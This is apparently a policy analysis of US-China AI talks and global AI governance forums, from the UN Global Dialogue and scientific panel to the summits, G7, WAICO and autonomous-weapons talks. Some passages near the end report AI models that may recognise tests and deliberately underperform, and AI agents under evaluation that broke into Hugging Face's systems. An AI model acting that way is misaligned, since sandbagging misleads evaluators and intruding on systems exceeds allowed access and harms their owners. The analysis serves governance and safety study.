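The September texts set a deadline for one more exchange but no schedule for later ones. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date for it separate from the Shenzhen summit, and neither appears to have announced since then that the exchange took place. Bessent had said that the summit would advance the dialogue, so the two sides may count it as the exchange. If they do, a conversation between presidents has replaced the expert exchange that Bessent described.

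Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The known agenda is trade, including tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of a tariff truce. Neither government appears to have announced an AI agreement for Miami. The leaders are meeting this often partly because China happens to be hosting APEC in the same year that the United States is hosting the G20. In most years, a dialogue that relies on such occasions will have fewer opportunities.

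In practice, the AI talks have been better insulated from other disputes than their design would suggest. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that before the summit, the State Department sanctioned three Chinese firms over satellite imagery that had helped Iran strike American forces, and the White House accused Chinese entities in a memo of stealing frontier AI on an industrial scale. The summit still went ahead. On 8 September, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, and Beijing called the charge "groundless". Less than two weeks later, Bessent and He Lifeng discussed AI in New York.

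The Shenzhen summit was a harder test because on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. The United States had also signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. Asked that day whether this agreement would affect the summit, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning criticised "closed and exclusive" circles in AI but said the two sides were still in contact about the meeting (China News Service, 2026). After the summit, Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

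So both governments have been willing to talk about AI while they punish each other over it. But the AI dialogue is not institutionally separate from the trade talks, since it began within them and is led by the same officials. This has advantages, because the trade talks meet often and involve people close to the presidents. But if the trade talks collapse, the AI dialogue could lose both its meetings and its leaders. Separating the two would not be enough to keep the dialogue going, since the Geneva talks were separate and still lapsed.

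To protect the dialogue, MacCarthy and Schonander would limit it to technical dangers such as cyberattacks, misuse of AI for weapons, and unreliable systems, and leave out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. Beijing may not accept these limits. Chinese commentators expect Washington to tighten export controls whatever the two sides discuss, according to Asia Times (2026). For China, access to chips is a large part of the AI dispute, and a dialogue that excludes it would mostly address American concerns.

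### Habits of contact, or symbols?

The case for modest channels is that officials cannot build trust quickly in an emergency. In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue for holding regular talks before anything goes wrong. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the September summit's emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management suggested a similar effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The 1963 hotline is the usual precedent because it also began as a small step between rivals who went on competing.

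Sceptics doubt that anyone will use the channel when it matters, or that it will alter the race. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore told Lim and Kok that a notification system was easily within reach as a confidence-building measure, but that "little will change" in the competition itself. Specialists quoted in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* had already called the promise of the May channels uncertain. The agreement also lets both leaders report progress without giving anything up, and Bessent presented AI as a major achievement after both the Beijing and Shenzhen meetings.

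Much of this disagreement is about whether trust has to come first. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that substance would come "only after mutual trust is built". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University replied in effect that an alert system doesn't require strategic trust, only a recognition that both countries are vulnerable.

Each is probably right about a different part of the September agreement. A government whose AI system has escaped its control has a selfish reason to tell a nuclear-armed rival that it was an accident, so an incident channel can work between states that distrust each other. Exchanging test methods is harder, because a good test of a dangerous capability also reveals what to build and what the tester fears. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with non-sensitive technical information and warns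 that distrust could hinder even that.

Routine use of a channel between the two governments would be better evidence of durability than another summit. If they exchanged warnings about several minor incidents and answered each other's questions, their officials would learn what a normal message looks like. Neither government has reported such an exchange. If they first use the channel in a serious emergency, they will be doing so when both have the most reason to suspect a trick.

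### What Track II talks have contributed

In Track II dialogue, experts or former officials meet without formally representing their governments. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution have run such a dialogue on AI since October 2019, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). It began four years before Biden and Xi agreed to official talks, and it outlasted the freeze that followed the Geneva meeting.

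Its most visible contribution is continuity. CISS published the June 2026 report, which covers how both countries develop, use and govern AI, while officials were still preparing their first exchange. The same institutions also supply ideas to the official debate. Sun, who works at CISS, has said an alert system would need, among other things, designated contacts, a way to classify incidents and emergency procedures, none of which the governments have published.

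It is harder to establish whether the CISS and Brookings talks influenced the Lima statement or the September channel. The talks resemble the network of arms control experts whom Adler credited with preparing ideas for Cold War governments. Adler could trace particular ideas from that network into a treaty, but no comparable public record links these talks to either agreement. Officials may have reached the same conclusions on their own, since a ban on automated nuclear launch and a crisis line are fairly obvious proposals.

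After Trump and Xi agreed in May to resume official talks, CISS asked in *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026) what unofficial (Track II) talks could still add. Experts in these talks could usefully review past AI accidents and work out which ones each side would have wanted to hear about, and how soon. They can disagree about such cases without committing their governments, and officials could adopt any classification the experts agree on.

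## What can the UN, the AI summits and other forums decide?

If American and Chinese officials do agree on which AI accidents to report to each other, their rules will cover only two countries. The other 191 members of the United Nations have to raise AI in one of several other forums: a UN dialogue open to everyone, a series of summits with changing hosts, the G7, a new organisation in Shanghai, and long-running talks on autonomous weapons.

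| Forum | Who takes part | What it can decide, and how | Latest result | Who follows up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members, with companies, researchers and campaigners | Nothing binding; two chairs write a summary | An 18-page summary, September 2026 | Two new chairs for each session |
| UN Security Council | 15 states | Binding resolutions, with nine votes and no veto from the five permanent members | A briefing on frontier AI, September 2026 | The Council itself |
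| AI summits | Whoever the host invites | Political statements, which each state can decline | New Delhi statement, February 2026 | Mostly the next host |
| G7 | Seven rich democracies, the EU and guests | Political declarations, by consensus | Évian declarations, June 2026 | The next country to hold the presidency |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | At least 34 signatories, none of them Western | Cooperation among its members | Founding agreement, July 2026 | A headquarters in Shanghai |
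| Autonomous weapons talks | Parties to a 1980 weapons treaty | A new protocol, if no party objects | Draft elements for a possible agreement | The treaty's conferences |

Only the Security Council can impose a duty on a government against its will, and so far its members have only given speeches at their meetings on AI.

### The UN Global Dialogue

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN members promised to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting on how to govern it. They then took eleven months to agree on the terms for both. The General Assembly adopted the terms without a vote on 26 August 2025, so even the United States let them pass.

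Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), governments come to the Dialogue "to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned". They meet for at most two days a year, alternately in Geneva and New York, alongside another UN event. The Dialogue does not cover military AI. For each session, the Assembly's president appoints two Co-Chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, who choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. The summary does not need governments' approval, so it is hard to block, but governments do not have to stand by it.

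The Assembly gave the Dialogue no budget. The Secretary-General must staff it "within existing resources", and the Assembly encouraged governments, foundations and private companies to contribute the rest, provided they do so publicly. AI developers could therefore help pay for the meeting where governments discuss how to regulate them.

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, describe all 193 UN members as taking part. But the Co-Chairs counted delegations from 163 countries, with more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. By either count, it was the widest official meeting on AI governance so far.

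Organisers had consulted for six months beforehand and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with computing power, skills and institutions. Most other groups put safety first. Many governments came to Geneva mainly worried about being left out of AI. That worry is reasonable, but a two-day forum that addresses it will have little time to discuss limits on frontier developers.

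The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. Michael Kratsios, the director of her office, had said more bluntly in February, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, in SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that the United States was the only country to push back when the UN launched the Dialogue in September 2025. It interprets Kratsios's speech as sceptical even of voluntary arrangements.

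China took nearly the opposite position. Its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, called for the UN to be the "main channel" and for a focus on capacity-building (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva*, 2026). He defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products without being forced to take sides. This position is popular with poorer states and requires little sacrifice from Beijing, since Chinese companies publish the models that many of those states would choose. Konstantinos Komaitis, a specialist in internet policy, writes in *The Internet Had a North Star* (2026) that both powers' representatives walked the corridors in Geneva but showed little willingness to make collective commitments.

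The Co-Chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published their summary on 8 September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the four areas in which they saw governments converging:

- AI holds promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
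- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, throughout an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The first, second and fourth are hard to disagree with, but the third is more doubtful. For *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), three legal scholars reviewed the statements that delegations made in Geneva. They found that the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights either, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on human rights law. Not mentioning human rights doesn't mean opposing them, and all of these countries had accepted a resolution that lists them among the Dialogue's topics. Still, the "convergence" is the judgement of two ambassadors,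 and nobody had to sign it. The scholars think access to AI is the only theme on which this forum could produce real commitments.

Geneva also produced a proposal called the "Dialogue of Dialogues", under which the UN would connect existing initiatives without trying to regulate anyone. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) supports the proposal but concedes that it cannot impose binding limits on the United States or China. Its most practical element is Costa Rica's suggestion of a "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Governments would agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible formats for reporting incidents, but would not have to agree on how strict their rules should be.

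### What happens to the Dialogue after 2027

The second session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October the Assembly's president appointed the ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, Cha Ji-hoon and Mutryce Agatha Williams, to lead the preparations, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026). Their task is harder than their predecessors' because, as well as writing a summary, they must hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings on priority areas". *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, reports that the first Co-Chairs found views still divided on the scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance.

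These understandings will feed into the Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact, at which members can decide whether the Dialogue continues. The resolution places the review in the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027 and lasts a year. The New York centre expects the review that September. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of developing countries, expects it between October 2027 and August 2028. He writes that members could renew the Dialogue as it is, give it a negotiated outcome, begin work on a treaty, or end it. The resolution refers to annual meetings but names places only for 2026 and 2027. Participants in a July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise took this to mean that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session.

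UN members will have taken at least three years to go from promising a forum to deciding whether to keep it. The UN's scientific panel estimates that the software tasks AI agents can handle double every four to seven months, which is more than a thirtyfold increase over three years.

The Dialogue is also losing its best-known advocate, António Guterres, who steps down as Secretary-General after ten years. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls his departure critical for global AI governance. His successor can't abolish the Dialogue, because the Assembly created it, but Chatham House warns that it could become a lower priority. That may be nearly as bad as abolition, because the Dialogue relies on existing resources.

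### The Security Council takes a briefing

On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council, the one UN body that can compel states, held a ministerial meeting on frontier AI. France, which held the Council's presidency that month, called the meeting. It was the Council's first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

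The invited speakers made more concrete proposals than most governments did. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and building evaluation systems that states could use to check each other's commitments.

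Two permanent members, the United States and Russia, objected to this direction. Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Russia's deputy ambassador, named as Alexander Repkin in Xinhua's Chinese-language report, said that each state should decide at home how to keep AI under human control. Either country could veto a resolution. France did not put the question to a vote because it had called a briefing, which is a format for speeches.

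### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain started the AI summits with a narrow subject, the risks of frontier AI. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration on those risks. Oweke credits the declaration with giving governments a shared vocabulary for them. In Seoul six months later, governments agreed to link the AI safety institutes of ten countries and the EU, and sixteen companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks from their models. China attended but did not join the ministers' statement.

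The subject changed at the February 2025 summit, which France called the AI *Action* Summit and filled with investment announcements. About sixty countries, including China and India, signed the closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused, for different reasons. Vice-President JD Vance used his speech to attack excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

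India's summit in February 2026 had *Impact* in its title and sought to give developing countries a larger voice. At the summit, Kratsios made his remark about totally rejecting global governance the day before the closing statement appeared. The United States then endorsed the statement, along with China and more than eighty other countries. The statement was easy for the United States to endorse because it contained only voluntary initiatives.

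The drift occurred partly because each host chooses the theme, and France wanted investment while India wanted access. But governments' priorities had also changed. Yao (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, notes that Britain and the United States had renamed their AI safety institutes and that Western countries were playing down safety in their diplomacy. If the 2025 host had insisted on the Bletchley agenda, fewer governments might have attended. Switzerland will host the next summit in 2027, and Oweke sees early signs that it will return to safety and security.

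Few of the summits' promises were specific enough to check. The companies' promise in Seoul was an exception, because it required each of them to publish a safety plan by the Paris summit. In March 2025, a month after that deadline, the list of signatories had grown to twenty, and METR, an American research nonprofit, counted twelve published plans. In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its promise by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without full safety information. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The summits had not set up a body to settle such disputes, and South Korea was no longer the host.

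Even so, this record is better than that of the leaders' declarations, whose effects Oweke calls "uneven and unclear at best". Although nobody enforced the promise, it was precise enough for outsiders to count who had kept it.

### The G7 at Évian

A small group like the G7 should find it easier to agree. France hosted the G7 leaders at Évian from 15 to 17 June 2026 and, for the first time, invited the heads of AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral. According to Tanner and colleagues, the executives discussed regulation, networks and infrastructure with the leaders over a working lunch. Leaders from India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt also took part.

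The leaders adopted nine declarations. The most detailed result on AI concerned children. It covered chatbots that adapt their language to a user's age, safety by design, and coordinated measures against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Leaders also discussed sharing information on AI incidents and securing supply chains. Child protection was also one of the strongest themes in Geneva three weeks later. It may be the easiest subject for governments to agree on, because no state thinks protecting children less would give it an advantage over its rivals.

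The G7's main work on frontier AI is the Hiroshima AI Process of 2023, which produced a code of conduct for developers. The OECD later built a scheme in which companies report how they follow the code. The G7's digital ministers updated this scheme in May 2026, but the leaders' texts in June did not mention it.

The scheme survives this neglect because the OECD has permanent staff to run it. The G7 has no permanent staff, and the country holding each year's presidency sets the agenda. The United States takes over in 2027. Its government rejects global governance of AI, and its officials will decide whether the promises made at Évian get any follow-up.

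### A new organisation in Shanghai

China has gone furthest in giving its forum a legal form. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founders. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), bringing the total to at least thirty-four.

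President Xi presented WAICO as a response to the call of the Global South. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's earlier proposals. His endorsement was useful to Beijing, which has created a separate channel for AI governance while saying that the UN should be the main one.

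The agreement commits WAICO to making AI "beneficial, safe and fair". It would be difficult for a member to breach that aim, or for anyone to prove a breach. By the tests at the start of this inquiry, WAICO now needs its members to give it money, staff and duties specific enough to fail at. In the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, speakers doubted that members would do so. They noted that no Western and few African countries had joined, and saw the July ceremony as more about optics than clear commitments. They also thought that China had so far helped other countries more through its companies' published models than through its diplomacy. Togo and Sudan have since signed, which slightly weakens the point about Africa.

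The American counterpart is the Pax Silica supply-chain partnership. Ten partners, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, joined at its second summit in June 2026, bringing it to 24 signatories. Participants in the same discussion feared that the two groupings would harden the division of the world into American and Chinese camps. This has not fully happened, as Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and co-founded WAICO in July, presumably because it wants both American chips and Chinese models. Other governments may do the same as long as neither the US nor China makes them choose.

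### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

The longest negotiation about AI concerns weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The General Assembly kept military AI out of the Global Dialogue, so states discuss these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which they can add protocols on particular arms. The treaty's parties first discussed autonomous weapons in 2014, referred the issue to a formal group of experts in 2017, and agreed on eleven non-binding principles in 2019.

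The states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which autonomous weapons are discussed, decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block the rest. At the treaty's review conference in 2021, most states wanted to start negotiating binding rules on these weapons, but a few military powers, including Russia and the United States, did not. In March 2022 Russia refused to accept the agenda for the treaty's expert group, and the experts had to meet informally.

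Under the mandate that ran out in 2026, a carefully worded compromise, the experts were to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". They could draft the contents of an agreement but could not say whether it would be a treaty. Under their two-tier working text, states would ban weapons that they cannot use in line with the laws of war and regulate the others, for example by limiting the targets, duration and area of an attack. The experts were to report to the next review conference, in November 2026.

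Guterres asked in 2023 for a binding treaty by 2026. The mandate for the talks could not deliver one by itself, and a new protocol to the existing treaty takes effect only six months after twenty states have accepted it. No limit on autonomous weapons from these talks therefore binds any army in December 2026. National policy moves faster. On 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. The same memorandum told it to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their products.

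A large majority of states would like to go further than the consensus rule allows. In December 2024, 166 states voted in the General Assembly for more consultations on autonomous weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The majority could negotiate outside the 1980 treaty, as other groups of states did over landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Both efforts produced strict bans in little more than a year, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither.

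### Why the results are so thin

The need for consensus is most often blamed for the weakness of these forums, and consensus does get harder to reach as more governments take part. Suppose that each government has a 99% chance of accepting a text, independently of the others. Seven governments would all accept it 93% of the time, but 193 governments would do so only 14% of the time. Real governments influence one another, and few like to object alone, so large UN meetings agree on texts more often than this. They do so by weakening the text until the last objector accepts it, so the meeting looks like a success but the text requires less.

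The lack of permanent staff is a less visible problem. After a summit, someone has to write to the signatories, collect their reports and check who hasn't sent one. Most of this work falls to the next host, whose officials are busy planning their own summit and have little interest in promises made at an earlier one. Elonnai Hickok of the Global Network Initiative, a group that works on human rights and technology, told Komaitis that the summits and the UN Dialogue have "produced few sustained mechanisms for collective action".

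When several forums cover AI, a government that dislikes a demand in one can point to its good work in another. The duplication burdens poorer countries most. In the summer of 2026, a diplomat who followed AI could have gone to Évian in mid-June, to Washington for Pax Silica the week after, to Geneva in early July and to Shanghai ten days later. In Geneva, the UN Dialogue overlapped with another UN forum on the information society and, on its second day, with the International Telecommunication Union's AI for Good summit. A large foreign ministry can send a team to each meeting, but a ministry with one or two people for all digital matters has to choose among them. The Assembly left help with travel to voluntary donors. In Geneva, the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for commitments "backed by financing & measurable progress" (South Centre (2026)).

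Komaitis thinks inclusion should mean influence over the agenda, and by that measure the Geneva meeting was less inclusive than its attendance suggests. Delegates from developing countries spoke about infrastructure and access to computing power, and their hosts listened politely, but he found these concerns largely disconnected from the main debates. Monopolies, mass surveillance, lost jobs and military uses received much less attention than they deserved, probably because they were the topics most likely to divide the participants.

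Better procedures would help, but perhaps not very much. The Security Council has a permanent secretariat, needs only nine votes out of fifteen, and can bind every UN member. If procedure were the main problem, the Council should have produced the strongest rules on AI. It has produced none, because the states with the most to lose from such rules hold vetoes. WAICO has a treaty and a headquarters, but it is weak because the country with most of the world's AI chips has not joined. Weak procedures also look at least partly like a choice, since governments that wanted a powerful forum would not have given it two days a year and no budget.

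### The case for talking first

Defenders of the UN process accept most of these criticisms but dispute the standard behind them. Oweke argues that many developing countries have spent decades trying to correct international tax and debt rules that richer countries wrote without them, and that they want to be present from the start this time. On this view, the Dialogue's first product is a claim to legitimacy, because governments will be more willing to adopt any eventual rules if they took part in the discussion. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) makes the same argument but acknowledges that the inclusiveness that gives the forum its legitimacy also makes agreement harder.

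There is some evidence that governments are paying more attention to AI. It came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's debate in September 2026, up from five speeches four years earlier. But mentioning AI in a speech takes little effort, and powerful AI products would have drawn much of this attention without any UN forum. A better argument for such forums is that most countries will use AI built elsewhere. If 160 governments agreed on one set of terms for classifying risks and one format for incident reports, as Costa Rica proposes, developers would have a commercial reason to use them, whatever Washington thought of global governance.

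Some Chinese scholars propose combining the two approaches. Li Yan, who directs a technology institute at a government-linked think tank in Beijing, recommends in a journal of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) that states use "small cooperation" to drive "large mechanisms". A few governments would work out a practical rule and then bring it to the UN for the others to adopt. Child protection would be an obvious first candidate, since the G7 and the Geneva summary already overlap on it.

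The legitimacy argument is weakest for frontier models, which pose the greatest danger. Approval from 160 states that don't build these models gives the two that build nearly all of them little reason to accept limits. Participants in the July discussion expected little of substance from the General Assembly unless the United States and China first cooperated on particular problems. The tax talks that Oweke cites as a model show that a determined majority can open negotiations despite opposition from powerful states but can't make those states take part. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted to open negotiations on a tax convention although the United States and several other rich countries opposed it. The American delegation walked out of the first organisational session in February 2025, and the remaining governments continued without it.

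## Do governments share a common body of evidence about AI?

When the General Assembly appointed the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI in February 2026, the American delegation insisted on a vote and lost 117 to 2, joined only by Paraguay. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The panel only reviews research and can't make or negotiate rules. But a government that wants no global rules on AI has some reason to resist shared evidence too, because the rules on climate change grew out of shared evidence.

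### How the climate panel works

Governments founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. For each round of reports, they agree on an outline of the questions and nominate experts, and an elected bureau picks the authors. The authors review published studies rather than do new research. They state how confident they are in each finding and respond to thousands of comments from other experts and from governments.

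Government delegates then meet the lead authors for several days and go through the summary for policymakers line by line. A sentence stays in only if no government keeps objecting to it, but the authors can refuse wording that the full report does not support. In Madrid in 1995, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted a statement that people were changing the climate, and after long argument the participants settled on a "discernible" human influence. Because governments had accepted that sentence themselves, it was awkward for them to dispute it two years later, when they negotiated the Kyoto Protocol's binding limits on rich countries' emissions.

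Requiring governments to approve summaries of climate science has drawbacks. In 2014 delegates cut charts that sorted emissions by countries' income, because some governments feared the charts would hurt them in negotiations. A full assessment cycle takes six to seven years. Oweke notes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations) that approval has become harder as climate science has become more politicised. Global emissions have also mostly kept rising since 1995, which suggests that an agreed summary does not guarantee strong rules.

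### A faster panel, further from governments

The UN gave its AI panel a different design.

| Step | Climate panel | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing experts | An elected bureau, mostly from governments' nominees | The Secretary-General proposes 40 people and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Setting the questions | Governments agree on an outline | The panel decides, within its mandate |
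| Control of the text | Governments comment on drafts and approve the summary | The panel decides alone |
| Time needed | Six to seven years per cycle | A year; the first report took about three months |
| Use by negotiators | An official input to the Paris Agreement's five-yearly stocktake | A presentation at the Global Dialogue |

António Guterres chose 40 people for the panel from more than 2,600 candidates, after three UN bodies had reviewed the applications, the Inquirer reports. Their terms run until February 2029. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and the United States and China have two each. The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected two co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

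The UN's AI panel has a narrow mandate. The General Assembly asked it for one "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive" report a year, plus shorter briefs as needed. The panel synthesises existing research rather than testing models itself, and it must leave out military AI. It therefore can't tell Washington and Beijing whether human control of AI weapons works in practice, which is the subject of their presidents' vaguest understanding.

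Governments argued over how independent the panel should be. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted a light link through which governments could guide the panel's administration and have more say in nominating experts. Rich countries refused any such link. Nearly everyone wanted to keep technology companies at a distance, yet four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. Governments also could not agree on the panel's working methods, so they specified almost none. Britain then asked the new members to decide how they would handle evidence and disagreements, and to publish their decision.

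The panel's funding is another weak point. The Assembly gave it no budget of its own, and its first report lists contributions from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. These ties don't prove that anyone softened a finding, and four days before Ahmed's article the panel had published a harsh assessment of an OpenAI failure. But without a secure budget, the panel will keep facing questions about whether donors influence its findings.

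Independence from governments also means that no government has agreed to the text. At the climate panel, an American delegate has to accept a sentence or object to it during the meeting, whereas the US government can truthfully say that the findings on AI are other people's.

### What the July 2026 report found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. The report reflects broad agreement among the panel's 40 members, who did not have to endorse every point.

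Its central argument is that AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone's capacity to measure them. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Such tests are becoming less useful because the best models have nearly solved many of them and models sometimes memorise published answers. Some models can also recognise a test and could deliberately underperform on it, which matters most when the test is for a dangerous ability. Developers design most safety tests, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share.

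The panel acknowledges that researchers do not know some important things. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by about 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. Both findings may be right, because the same technology can have different effects under different labour laws and business habits. It is hard to write one summary for 193 governments when effects can vary this way and most of the evidence comes from rich countries and concerns AI in English. In Tigrinya, for example, a language of seven to nine million people in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

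The most inconvenient gap for negotiators is in the evidence about rules. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, and found that their effects are rarely measured, so even a government that accepts every warning in the text can't learn from it which rule would help.

Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems, and that policymakers will copy the omission. The criticism is fair to the definition but less fair to the rest of the text, where the panel attributes 91% of notable models in 2025 to private companies and observes that these firms decide on training data, safeguards and release.

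### The evidence dilemma

The panel's best-known point is that governments need evidence before making large decisions, but clear evidence may arrive too late for those decisions to help. The panel took this "evidence dilemma" from the International AI Safety Report, an older assessment that Bengio also chairs.

A hypothetical calculation shows what the dilemma depends on. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a type of AI system will cause harm worth 100, and that a safety rule costs 5 and would prevent all of it. A government that acts now pays 5 for certain. A government that waits pays nothing if the danger turns out to be imaginary. If the danger is real, it pays 5 for the rule and also suffers whatever harm it can no longer prevent. Let *r* be the share of the harm that a late rule can still prevent. Waiting then costs, on average,

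0.1 × [5 + 100 × (1 − *r*)].

This equals 5 when *r* is 0.55. The government should wait for better evidence if a late rule would still prevent more than 55% of the harm, and act now if it would prevent less.

Two governments can therefore accept the same 10% estimate and still disagree about what to do. If one puts the cost of the rule at 20, perhaps because it fears losing its lead to a rival, it will never find acting now worthwhile, even if a later rule would prevent no harm. Much of the quarrel between Washington and its critics is about the cost of restraint, so shared evidence would settle only part of it.

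The calculation also leaves out measures that are much less burdensome than a full rule. A government can require tests or reports now to shorten the wait for evidence. The panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and favours such measures, including continuous monitoring of systems after release and private test sets that developers cannot train on.

Delay matters more for AI than for climate. At the doubling rate the panel cites, by the time a meeting uses a year-old study, AI agents can complete software tasks three to eight times longer than when the study was done. If that trend lasted for six years, the length of a climate assessment cycle, the tasks would become more than a thousand times longer.

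The panel publishes briefs to address this problem. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 21 September the panel released an assessment of the breach, announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The panel concluded that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could control more capable agents, but it did not predict a severe loss of control. Few international bodies work this fast, but the speed meant less checking. The panel issued the text as an advance unedited version, and Oweke notes that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

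### Do two global reports duplicate each other?

Britain led governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit in launching the International AI Safety Report, on the view that a shared picture of reality is an important first step towards collective action (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, published in February 2026. Participating governments nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers control the text.

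The two assessments do overlap on the dangers of frontier AI. They have the same chair and draw on much of the same research, and the UN panel cites the Safety Report for several of its main claims, including one about developers' control over test data. Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks, because if the Safety Report misjudged a risk, the UN panel could easily repeat the mistake.

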